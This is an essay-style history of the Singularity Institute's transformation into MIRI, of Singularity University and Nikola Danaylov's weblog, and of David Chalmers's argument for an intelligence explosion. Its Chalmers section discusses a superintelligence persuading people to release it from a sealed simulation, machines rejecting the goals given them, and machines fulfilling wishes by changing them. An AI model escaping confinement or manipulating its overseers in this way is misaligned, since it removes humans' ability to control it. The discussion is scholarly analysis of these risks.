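In an interview with the Skype co-founder and donor Jaan Tallinn (GiveWell, 2011), GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky asked what useful papers or tools the institute had produced. Tallinn answered that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute to donors. He thought that an AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because any mistake in the theory could be fatal. He preferred AI that works as a tool, like a map program that suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that people might be unable to check a plan from a far more intelligent planner, so even a tool would need to know what people would object to.

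The institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser, wanted more research and less outreach, and in 2012 the institute moved its courses on rational thinking to a separate organization. That December it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a training organization that Kurzweil had co-founded in 2008, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

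MIRI (2013) also cited market research in its announcement. Researchers had told it they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that a general name would still fit if the work changed. When the new website opened in February, MIRI (2013) described a move away from "movement-building". Fox pointed out that the new name also avoided a second embarrassing term, "artificial intelligence", which still had a bad reputation in parts of the software industry.

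The word "singularity" had caused trouble for years. Yudkowsky (2001) had complained, in a letter he reposted to a mailing list, that people increasingly used it for charts of processing power. The science journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that an interview in 2008 had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a follower of Kurzweil. By 2013 Fox thought Singularity University had little to do with the singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense, and had heard its graduates say that they had been "at Singularity last week".

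"Singularitarian" had changed meaning too. In 2005 Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, a definition that requires no activism. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps jokingly, that the original activists call themselves "elder Singularitarians". A few people still use the word. One, who wrote Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, prints it on his business card to indicate a set of views about AGI.

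In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, Bostrom gave the clearest reasons for avoiding the word "singularity". He wrote that people had used it in too many different senses, and that it had picked up an almost millenarian air of technological utopia. Most of these senses and associations had nothing to do with his argument, so he used more precise terms, such as "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". An earlier blog post, *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, had made the simpler objection that scientists already used the word for something else.

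*Superintelligence* reached many readers who would probably have ignored a book about the singularity. Gillis observed in a review of the book that MIRI was less marginal than it had been. The change of vocabulary doesn't fully explain the book's reach, because Bostrom's reputation and his post at Oxford also helped. But it let him discuss Yudkowsky's problem without having to defend Kurzweil's dates.

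### From Friendly AI to a campaign against superintelligence

A month after the last summit, the institute had held a very different event. MIRI (2013) described a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection with four participants, among them Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. They wanted to know how an AI that rewrites itself could be sure of keeping its goals. It would have to trust the reasoning of its successor, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult. If □P means that a formal system can prove P, then for any sufficiently strong system:

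if the system proves (□P → P), then it proves P.

A system that trusted its own proofs about every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. The participants partly overcame a related obstacle by using probabilities, which let a system describe its own beliefs almost exactly. The mathematics was careful, but it was still far from a working AI.

Over the next few years, "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" as the usual name for the problem, and the work spread to universities and AI companies. Christiano joined OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. Some of the institute's critics also became supporters. Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky had co-founded, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its grants to MIRI totaled more than $14.7 million by July 2022.

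In 2020 MIRI told supporters that its main new line of research had largely failed, and in 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone. The institute turned to public warnings, and in 2024 it set up a governance team to work on international rules for AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would destroy humanity. Later that year the governance team drafted a treaty to limit the size of AI training runs and place large clusters of AI chips under international monitoring. In 2026 the institute was still campaigning for a halt.

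Yudkowsky had rejected such a ban in 2000 because he thought it would only pass the work to less scrupulous people. The draft treaty relies on inspection to prevent that. A handful of factories make the most advanced AI chips, and the data centres that use them are large and use a lot of power, so governments could check on one another. Inspection would become much harder if better software allowed a small, easily hidden cluster to do the same work.

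## "Be Exponential" and "exponential change meets human values": two slogans compared

After the Singularity Institute dropped the word "singularity" in 2013, two other projects kept using it for a general audience. One was Singularity University, which had bought the institute's summit and taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies. By January 2018 it had summed up its purpose as "Be Exponential". The other was Singularity Weblog, where the writer Nikola Danaylov promises readers that "exponential change meets human values". Danaylov attacked the university's slogan as dangerous, but he and the university's leaders both took rapid growth for granted and believed that technology is a tool whose effects depend on the people who use it.

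### Singularity University and the grand challenges

Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who promoted private space flight, got the idea for Singularity University while reading *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. He proposed it to Kurzweil over dinner in 2008, according to the company's own *Education for exponential times*, and Kurzweil announced it at the TED conference in February 2009. About 40 students attended the first session that summer, paying $25,000 for nine weeks and living in dormitories at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. AVNetwork's *Silicon Valley’s Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems* cites Bloomberg's figure of 1,200 applications for those places. Singularity University is not an accredited university and gives no degrees.

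The founders wanted students to apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's "grand challenges". They meant technologies whose performance for a given price keeps doubling, as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predicts for anything that runs on information. Diamandis often illustrates the idea with footsteps. Thirty one-metre steps cover 30 metres, but if each step is twice as long as the one before, thirty steps cover more than a billion metres, or nearly 27 times round the Earth.

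Diamandis divides the course of such a technology into "six Ds". It becomes digitized, and its early growth is deceptive, because doubling a tiny number gives another tiny number. A camera that improves from 0.01 to 0.02 megapixels is still useless, but after ten doublings it has about 10 megapixels. The technology then becomes disruptive to established firms. Finally, it is demonetized, dematerialized and democratized. A photograph costs almost nothing, the camera becomes part of a phone, and nearly everyone has one. The scheme describes photography well but is less useful for forecasting, since many young technologies grow a little and then stop.

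Rob Nail, who was chief executive for most of the 2010s, set out the other half of the plan in Singularity University's *Singularity and the Global Grand Challenges*. He listed twelve challenges, six about resources (energy, environment, water, food, shelter and space) and six about society (security, governance, learning, health, disaster resilience and prosperity). Nail argued that progress on one helps with the others. Cheap energy makes clean water affordable, clean water makes it easier to end hunger, and less hunger means more security. Each step is plausible, but insecurity also causes hunger. War and bad government cause many famines in countries that could otherwise feed themselves, and cheaper technology does less about those causes.

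Diamandis expected mainly entrepreneurs to solve the world's biggest problems. In the World Economic Forum's *How exponential technologies will disrupt the world* (2015), he described these problems as the biggest business opportunities and summed up the teaching as "If you want to become a billionaire, help a billion people." A profit of one dollar from each of a billion people does make a billion dollars. But cigarette makers also have about a billion customers, so a billion people can want a product that doesn't help them. The people with the worst problems also tend to have the least money to spend on a solution.

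Students founded Matternet in 2011 to deliver goods by drone where roads are poor. Students also started Getaround, which let car owners rent out their vehicles. Neither company has come near a billion users.

### From a summer school to executive education

Singularity University began as a non-profit and became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider the public good, in 2012 and 2013. Its stated purpose stayed the same for a while. Salim Ismail, its first executive director, wrote in his 2014 book *Exponential Organizations* that fast-growing organizations have a "Massive Transformative Purpose", or higher aim. The CEO Magazine's *Salim Ismail, Founder, Singularity University & Former VP, Yahoo* reproduces some of his examples. Google's purpose was to organize the world's information, and Singularity University's was to "positively impact one billion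 people".

In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation, *Future U Has A Dark Past* (McBride, 2018), which reported that the company had dealt with allegations of assault and fraud and had lost its funding from Google, worth $1.5 million a year. The company's focus on profit frustrated some teachers. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) replied that many of the accusations concerned the earlier non-profit and people who had since left, and that outside audits had found the company's employment practices sound. He also said Google had reduced its support only because the company had already decided to postpone and redesign its summer programme. On money, he mainly disputed the order of events. Google did reduce its support for the programme, and 14 people lost their jobs.

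The postponed programme was the summer course on grand challenges, the one closest to the founders' original plan. Nail left in November 2019 as the company prepared further staff cuts, according to Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. By late 2026 the company mainly advertised a five-day course for senior leaders at a hotel in Mountain View, custom programmes for firms and a three-day course on biotechnology. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* lists the five-day course, for up to 120 people, at $15,900 each, excluding travel and accommodation. That is $3,180 a day, roughly five times the inflation-adjusted price for the students of 2009, who paid about $400 a day.

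The company has also sold online courses since August 2025. The advertisement for one of them, Singularity University's *Future-proof Your Life*, promises that customers will learn to spot huge opportunities "12-36 months before your competition". An advantage over competitors is a different product from a plan to end thirst, but the grand challenges are still part of the executive course. One session covers how leaders can address global problems, and in another a philosopher has participants build an AI and then compare what they intended with what they made.

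The company's own figures suggest that participants are satisfied. It counts more than 15,000 alumni. It reports on one page that 92 per cent of attendees said the course had a positive effect on their development, and on another that 92 per cent of alumni recommend it. Neither figure measures whether graduates solved any of the twelve challenges.

### Plagues are exponential too

Danaylov had some inside knowledge of the university, whose Graduate Studies Program had accepted him in 2011. In January 2018, a month before the Bloomberg investigation, he criticised it in *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential*, published under his pen name, Socrates (2018). He wrote that its graduates constantly used the words "disrupt", "innovate" and "exponential", always as praise. He pointed out that the Black Death and the influenza of 1918 had also spread exponentially, that Al-Qaeda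 was innovative on 11 September 2001, and that the Islamic State was disruptive well beyond the Middle East. He asked whether the university wanted people to be like them.

He concluded that the stress in "Be Exponential" falls on the wrong word, since people first have to decide what to be. A good project that grows slowly still does some good, whereas a harmful one that grows exponentially could be the end of everyone. This is easy to put in symbols. If a project has an effect v at the start and grows at a rate k, its effect after a time t is

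v·e^(kt).

The slogan recommends a high k, but the sign of v determines whether the result is good or bad. Ten doublings turn +1 into +1,024 and −1 into −1,024. A project that adds 1 a year reaches only 10 in a decade, but that is still far better than −1,024.

Danaylov then accused the university of mistaking a means for an end. He argued that people develop technology to suffer less, live well and be happy, never just to have more of it. "Solving humanity's grand challenges" had been a worthy end, he wrote, but "Be Exponential" amounts to telling people to be a tool. He also saw disruption as a means, arguing that nobody should disrupt San Francisco's food or water supply just for the sake of disruption, and that anyone who disrupts something needs a better replacement ready.

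Danaylov was right by the university's own standard. The university had offered "Be Exponential" as its Massive Transformative Purpose, a term Ismail had defined as a higher aim. The earlier promise to help a billion people met that definition, but "Be Exponential" does not. A defender could answer that a school may teach a skill without naming a purpose for it, but the university had presented this slogan as its purpose.

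Danaylov had less support for his suggestion that the slogan expressed a general confusion at the university. Nail's article on the grand challenges still described solving them as the mission. Nail wrote that the outcome would be determined by human ingenuity, collaboration and good intentions, "not by the technology itself", a view Danaylov could have endorsed. Danaylov also asked whether a for-profit company better served the personal interests of the people who ran it, but he offered no evidence, and the company had kept its promise to a billion people after it converted. Its later move to short, expensive courses for executives supports his suspicion more than anything he cited at the time.

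In February 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported a sad illustration of his first point. A group owned by the company had held a mostly maskless event in Santa Monica, led by Diamandis, despite a local stay-at-home order, and COVID-19 had spread among attendees. Although one bad decision does not refute a teaching method, this one suggests that people who know what an exponential curve looks like may still misjudge one they are living through.

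### A weblog by "Socrates"

Danaylov told his story to the philosopher Cadell Last in Philosophy Portal's interview *The Technological Singularity as Story*. He grew up in communist Bulgaria and was in his early teens when the Iron Curtain fell. Around 2006 he happened to read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* alongside *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross about a family that lives through a singularity. Kurzweil's graphs impressed him, but only the novel made them feel real. He later wrote a master's thesis in Canada about drone warfare, arguing that machines were for the first time making increasingly automated decisions about whether a person lived or died.

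He graduated during the 2008 financial crisis, sent out more than 300 applications and got one interview. He also applied to write for Singularity Hub, a news site that Singularity University later acquired, and heard nothing. So he taught himself to build web pages and started his own site. "Socrates" had been his nickname during military service, where it was an insult for someone who asked too many questions. He used it online partly because he feared the project would embarrass him. In 2009 he began recording interviews for a podcast, first called *Singularity 1 on 1* and now *Singularity.FM*.

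Singularity Weblog's About page describes the site as the place "where technology meets philosophy, exponential change meets human values", and where its makers "interview and create" the future as well as talk about it. The slogan was on the page throughout the second half of 2026, but it is unclear when Danaylov wrote it. Accounts of the site from about 2016 describe it in other terms, so the wording is probably several years younger than the blog. Danaylov had already expressed the idea behind it in the 2018 essay, where he wrote that technology is necessary but "not enough". He later put the same idea into a motto, "Technology is the How, not the Why or What", which appears at the foot of every page.

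Last asked Danaylov what message the slogan was meant to send. He answered that for years people had wrongly thought the podcast was about technology. He said technology was only the content, while the context was philosophy, meaning the question of whether a given technology makes people better or worse. He considers context more important because it determines which content has value.

Neither slogan is long enough to be a complete frame in Entman's sense, so the table fills in the missing parts from what each side wrote elsewhere.

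| | "Be Exponential" | "Exponential change meets human values" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People prepare for slow change and fall behind | People build powerful tools without deciding what they are for |
| Cause | The human mind expects straight lines | Means have taken the place of ends |
| Moral judgement | It is good to aim for very large effects | Purpose matters more than speed |
| Remedy | Learn to recognize and use fast-growing technologies | Ask better questions and tell better stories |
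| Intended audience | Executives, founders and policymakers | Anyone curious about the future, including executives |

Both slogans present change as already exponential and leave open only how to respond. Danaylov no longer fully believes this. He told Last that neither the speed nor the direction of technology follows a law. But a newcomer who reads only his slogan will take the speed as a fact, just as a customer of Singularity University will.

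The word "meets" suggests that technology and values develop separately and then come together for a conversation, which suits an interview show. The slogan leaves out how and when machines might surpass people, and which laws or institutions could do anything about it. It also leaves open whose values are meant and what should happen when they conflict. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition may be impossible to build, but it did offer an answer to both questions. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and a sales director could all agree that exponential change should meet human values and still disagree about what to do.

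Danaylov is often more specific in his posts. According to the site's index, Singularity Weblog (2026), he has attacked technology companies for lobbying to block AI regulation for ten years. He also cancelled his ChatGPT subscription over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon and urged his readers to do the same. These are definite policy positions that someone could give reasons for rejecting, which is hardly possible with the slogan.

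### Is technology only a "How"?

Danaylov's main assumption is that technology has no direction of its own. In the 2018 essay he called it a "magnifying mirror" with no essence, which enlarges whatever people put in front of it. If they put in garbage, they get exponential garbage back. He concluded that people should work on themselves and their purposes first.

Two well-known works on the history and politics of technology cast doubt on this. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines can embody forms of power in two ways. A particular design can settle a dispute in a community, whether or not anyone planned it. And some technologies seem to require a certain kind of political order, or at least to fit one much better than another.

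Winner's best example of an unplanned effect was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California had developed since the late 1940s. The researchers wanted cheaper tomatoes, and nobody intended to ruin small farmers. The machine cut the cost of harvesting, but it was so large and expensive, at more than $50,000, that it made sense only on a large farm. As a result, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by one estimate some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of that decade. Winner's example of a technology that requires a certain order was the atomic bomb, which any government, even a democratic one, has to keep under a strict chain of command.

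His most famous example is less well supported. He repeated a claim that the planner Robert Moses had built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep buses, and the poor and black visitors who rode them, away from the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the rules already banned buses from such parkways, so the bridges made little difference. The tomato harvester example does not depend on anyone's secret motives, so it is harder for Danaylov to answer.

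The historian Melvin Kranzberg made a similar point in the first of his six "laws", published in 1986: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their purpose, and that the same technology can have very different results in different circumstances. One of his examples was the pesticide DDT, which wealthy countries banned because it harmed wildlife but India kept using because it saved people from malaria.

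Danaylov's own examples of exponential harm, carbon dioxide and plastic pollution, fit Kranzberg's law better than they fit the mirror. People burned coal to heat their homes and wrapped food in plastic to keep it fresh. Those are decent purposes, and the damage came from the scale. Suppose that each of n users of a technology gains 100 units of benefit, while every user imposes a cost of 0.1 on every user. The total is then

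100n − 0.1n².

With 500 users, the technology produces a net benefit of 25,000. The net benefit falls to zero with 1,000 users and becomes a net harm of 200,000 with 2,000, although each person still wants the same thing. A magnifying mirror can only enlarge an image, but here growth turns a good result into a bad one. This makes "Be Exponential" worse advice than Danaylov realized, because even people with good purposes need to know when to stop expanding the technology's use.

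#### The best defence

Danaylov's strongest argument draws on twentieth-century history. He told Last that the Eastern bloc of his childhood had more or less the same technology as the West, including trains, cars and spacecraft, and that Europeans had used the same industrial technology to build fascism, communism and democracy. If technology determined how people live, these societies should have been much more alike.

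Danaylov's argument works well against the claim he mainly opposes, that technology has only one possible destination. He complains that people in Silicon Valley turn everyone else into spectators by describing technology's advance as unstoppable. Winner also rejected this kind of determinism. Kranzberg's fourth law is that nontechnical factors take precedence in decisions about technology policy, which is close to Danaylov's view that the big choices are ethical and therefore political.

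But a technology can leave several futures open and still favour some of them. Fascist, communist and democratic countries all had large factories with strict timetables, and all of them polluted their rivers. Particular designs also differed. In the 1930s the German government promoted a "people's receiver" with no shortwave band, which kept its price low but also made distant foreign stations harder to hear. Britain and Nazi Germany both had radio, but this difference in design mattered to German listeners.

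Danaylov tended to dismiss such details. Around 2011 and 2012, he would tell engineers at technical conferences that "nobody really cares about the details other than you". But the important details of the tomato harvester were its size and price, and a group that discussed only the purpose of growing tomatoes would have missed them. Today he wants people to consider ethics "by design at the outset", before a technology exists. This is good advice, but it makes sense only if a design can be better or worse in itself, which would be impossible if technology were a mirror without an essence.

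His view is therefore easiest to defend as advice to ask what a technology is for before asking how fast it can grow, and to keep asking, because the answer will depend on how the technology works. Danaylov moved in this direction in a 2026 post, "The Why Is a Discipline", where he accepts that a good purpose is not enough either. He uses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, to explain how an AI system can work exactly as designed and still produce bad results.

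The mirror metaphor is least convincing for superintelligence, the technology that gave Danaylov's site its name. A superintelligence might pursue different goals from the people who built it, which is why Yudkowsky and his successors treated human values as an engineering problem. Danaylov partly accepts this. He told Last that AI systems have to borrow their sense of good and bad from people through training and instructions, and that people will be in trouble the moment they lose control of AI. If they can lose control of it, AI is no longer just a means. Human enhancement is also difficult to fit into this view, because a technology that changes what people want also changes the values that were supposed to direct it.

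### From a manifesto to a story

Danaylov began as a much more ordinary enthusiast. Around 2010 he wrote "A Transhumanist Manifesto", which borrowed some phrasing from Rousseau and Marx. It presented biology as a prison for intelligence and immortality as the reward for escaping. About fifteen years later he looked back on it in a post whose summary reads, "Much has changed, including my perspective." He has made other public corrections, including an apology for an article that declared Bitcoin the financial singularity.

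Danaylov dates the change in his thinking to an interview with the Canadian science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder in the early 2010s. He had seen the whole world in terms of the singularity for four or five years, and Schroeder told him to treat it as one camera lens among several. Wide and long lenses both distort the scene, but a photographer learns more about it by changing lenses.

By 2020 Danaylov was arguing on Singularity Weblog that a "multiplicity" would be safer and ethically better than a singularity. He reasons from evolution, which branches in all directions, so life continues when one species dies out. The comparison works for cultures and ways of life, but it is less reassuring for superintelligent machines, because several competing machines might be more dangerous than one. Vinge feared this when he described an arms race between two states.

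The same comparison underlies Danaylov's quarrel with Kurzweil, whom he has interviewed and greatly admires. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of people with machines, and a last epoch in which intelligence spreads through all matter and the universe "wakes up". Danaylov objects that evolution has no final goal. A knife has a purpose, so a blunt knife is a bad knife. If humanity also had a single purpose, anyone who wanted to live differently would count as defective.

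Danaylov (2026) concludes in *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* that the future is a story and "not a prediction". He told Last that people who believe in an inevitable future might as well watch Netflix and eat pizza, whereas people who think of the future as a story can become its authors. The prison in his manifesto was biology, but now it is certainty about the future.

Danaylov is right that claims of inevitability can discourage people from acting, and that companies benefit when their critics give up. But a prediction doesn't have to claim that an outcome is inevitable. A rain forecast helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, someone who wants to change the course of AI needs to know roughly how much time there is and which outcomes are likely, and Danaylov's comparison of the future to a story provides neither estimate.

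The comparison also makes collective action look easier than it is. A novelist can decide that two rivals make peace, but eight billion co-authors face the kind of competition that Vinge thought nobody could stop. They can escape it only if they can make agreements and check that others keep them. Danaylov's more cautious image, of a futurist who helps people adjust their sails to a wind they cannot stop, is closer to the real difficulty. But it also concedes part of the Silicon Valley view he rejects, because the people in it do not choose the wind.

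In July and August 2026, Danaylov taught his version of the idea in "Singularity Summer", a €100 online course of eight lectures with the machine-learning researcher Thomas Hamelryck. He publishes his articles and interviews free and without advertising, but earns money from talks and consulting for business leaders, so he and Singularity University compete for some of the same customers.

### Guests, readers and reach

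Danaylov says that insisting on ethics made him very unpopular at the conferences of the early 2010s, where "nobody wanted to hear anything about ethics or philosophy". Engineers may have treated him that way, but it is not a fair description of the period, because the Singularity Institute had by then been working on the values of machines for about a decade. Danaylov adds that the whole world has since realized that technology is political. He does not claim to have caused this, and the behaviour of social media companies and the arrival of capable AI are much more likely causes.

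Danaylov's guests have included many who reject the singularity. In *Cory Doctorow on AI*, Danaylov (2012) recalls pursuing the novelist for two years to get an interview, in which Doctorow called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse". In *Me on Singularity Weblog*, Schroeder told his readers that Danaylov had "grilled" him for over an hour about technology, the singularity and his alternatives to it. He warned that much of what he had said might sound like gibberish, because he had covered so much ground without time to develop his ideas. Long interviews like these are good for finding out what guests believe, but they are a poor way to test whether those beliefs are true.

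The most detailed outside response came from Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute site that generally doubts that machines can match human minds. *Peering Into the Future with Nikola Danaylov* (2021) found "both wisdom and folly" in a series of chapters that Danaylov was publishing online. A later Mind Matters article in the same series, *Danaylov*, praised his view that technology is merely a tool but said that he expected far too much of AI. He had written that AI would probably equal human intelligence in time and that there was no reason for it to stop there. Progress since 2021 has favoured him on this point. The review also shows that his view of technology appeals to people who do not believe in the singularity at all. It may suit them better, since a machine that never has goals of its own is just a tool.

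Danaylov's About page describes *Singularity.FM* as the first and most influential podcast on its subject. It reports more than 300 interviews since 2009 and listeners in over 100 countries. The guests include Kurzweil, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The page gives the number of newsletter subscribers as more than 3,000, while Singularity Weblog's *Start Here* page gives it as more than 4,000, without explaining the difference.

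These numbers show that Danaylov has worked steadily for seventeen years and that well-known people are willing to talk to him. They suggest a small, loyal readership. They cannot show how many people listen to a typical episode, because a single listener adds a country to the list, or whether anyone thinks differently afterwards. Singularity University's claim to have inspired over 200,000 leaders has the same weakness. Better evidence of influence would be other people adopting Danaylov's arguments and crediting him, or an organization changing course after he criticized it.

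Singularity University now divides its five-day course into "Why", "What" and "How", the same three words as in Danaylov's motto, and puts "Why" first, as he had demanded. This is probably a coincidence, because the business speaker Simon Sinek had made those words popular with executives in 2009, in a talk and a book called *Start with Why*. On the first day, participants learn why exponential change matters for opportunity, competitiveness and impact, whereas Danaylov wanted them to ask what the change is for.

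The clearest influence anyone has described is that of a guest, Schroeder, on the host, Danaylov. Schroeder's remark about lenses persuaded Danaylov to stop treating the singularity as the only way to see the future, and Danaylov was still repeating the remark more than a decade later.

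## David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion and the replies

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the case for an intelligence explosion as a numbered argument, to make clear which step a critic rejected. Listeners often could not tell this when Danaylov's guests discussed the singularity, because the guests could talk about it in any order. Chalmers is best known for the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why brain processes come with any experience. He had thought about machines that design better machines since his student days in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s, and he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. After speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit, he published *The Singularity* (2010) in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He regretted that academics had left the subject to internet forums, popular books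 and the Singularity Institute.

### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers used "AI" only for machines at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. People will create AI before long, unless a defeater stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
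3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, barring defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He defined a defeater as anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

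Chalmers gave two arguments that people can build human-level AI. The first is that they could emulate a brain by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Every organ of the body seems to be a machine, and scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a machine could copy a person's behaviour and still understand nothing. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

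In Chalmers's argument, AI should soon lead to AI+, or more intelligent machines, if people build it by a method they can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not such a method, he remarked, because better sex does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not one either, because making an emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. But engineers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution, and Chalmers expected one of these to be available.

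The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs one more intelligent than itself.

### When gains compound and when they run out

This last step rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which is that any rise in intelligence brings at least a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The table starts from an intelligence of 1 and compares this case with two in which the gains shrink.

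| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 per cent | 2.6 | 6.7 | 117 | None |
| 10 per cent at first, then 95 per cent of the previous gain | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 per cent at first, then half of the previous gain | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With constant gains, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the forty-ninth generation. Chalmers needed the gains to continue only long enough to reach AI++. With halving gains, which he used to illustrate how the thesis might fail, intelligence nearly stops growing after four or five generations. In the middle row, intelligence after ten generations is only about a sixth lower than with constant gains, so an observer could tell little from early progress about whether a limit lay ahead.

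Chalmers thought 10 per cent more ability would, if anything, bring a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. His example was Alan Turing, who was only a relatively small amount better as a designer than an average person, yet produced a computer when the average person would have produced nothing important. He also argued that designers can leap to a promising design far from the current one, whereas evolution has to move in small steps.

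All these figures depend on a scale that gives "10 per cent more intelligent" a meaning. On a logarithmic version, constant percentage gains become constant additions and the thesis fails, so Chalmers required a measure that fits people's ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also offered a version of the argument that does not use the concept of intelligence. If programming ability can amplify itself, because better programmers write better programming machines, then any other ability that rises with it will explode too. He found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

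Chalmers considered a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle, since people might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide not to build its successors. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Vinge had made the same argument about competition in 1993.

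### Good values and the sealed simulation

Chalmers connected the question of what a superintelligence would want to an old philosophical dispute. David Hume held that values are independent of reason, so a perfectly rational being could have any goals. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion should also produce a "morality explosion". Yudkowsky had believed something similar as a teenager. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain.

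Even if Kant's view is right, a rational machine might judge the goals people gave it irrational and reject them, which would make it harder to control. It might also be moral without protecting people. Chalmers thought a case could be made that replacing humans with more intelligent and complex beings would be good from a neutral standpoint, however bad it would be for the humans.

On Hume's view, the designers have to supply the values. Chalmers considered several ways to do this:

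- They could build machines that only answer questions or carry out set tasks. He expected this to be unstable, because someone would eventually build a machine with goals of its own.
- They could start from emulated or enhanced people, who would bring human values with them, including faults that people at least understand.
- They could program or train good values into a machine. With a machine that learns, they control the values only indirectly, by rewarding some actions and not others.
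- They could give early machines a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

Like Yudkowsky, Chalmers thought that leaving a value out of a machine could be fatal. He did not expect humans to survive in the long run beside a machine that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. A machine that valued fulfilling human wishes might do so by changing the wishes. He considered Yudkowsky's hope of a machine with provably friendly goals an ideal, but thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to come about that way.

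Chalmers also proposed creating AI inside a simulated world, where people could watch how it behaved before giving it access to the real one. He called the perfect version a "leakproof singularity" but argued that it was impossible, because a machine that nobody observes is useless and any observation lets information out. Like Vinge, he expected a superintelligence to persuade people to release it, especially if it understood human psychology. People would therefore also have to stop information from getting in, including human texts and any hint that someone had designed the simulated world. Even then, he thought a superintelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, so the method could help only with earlier machines. Switching off the simulation might also be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious, though people could slow it down instead.

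AI companies have done nearly the reverse of the main precaution Chalmers recommended. They trained their models on as much human writing as they could get, released them to the public and connected them to the internet, which made the models useful.

### Would an uploaded person survive?

Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for people if superintelligent machines arrive: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, which in the long run would probably require uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Kurzweil had treated merging with machines mainly as an engineering problem, but Chalmers asked whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

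Chalmers argued that a person would probably stay conscious if their neurons were replaced one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change. If the final system were unconscious, consciousness would have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both hard to believe. The argument assumes that circuits can copy everything relevant that a neuron does.

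Chalmers found personal identity much harder and gave an argument on each side. Suppose a scanner uploads Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. It is hard to see why destroying BioDave should turn the copy into Dave, so destructive uploading looks like death. Now suppose surgeons instead replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month for a hundred months. No single month seems to kill him, so he seems to survive as a full upload. If he could survive the same process in an hour or a minute, this suggests he could also survive it in an instant.

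Chalmers did not claim to settle this. He said he would hesitate before destructive uploading but would accept gradual uploading, which he thought at least as good as ordinary survival, or close to it. He also considered whether a superintelligence might use recordings and writings to reconstruct people who die too early. His own strategy was to write about the subject so that someone might reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

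### The replies of 2012

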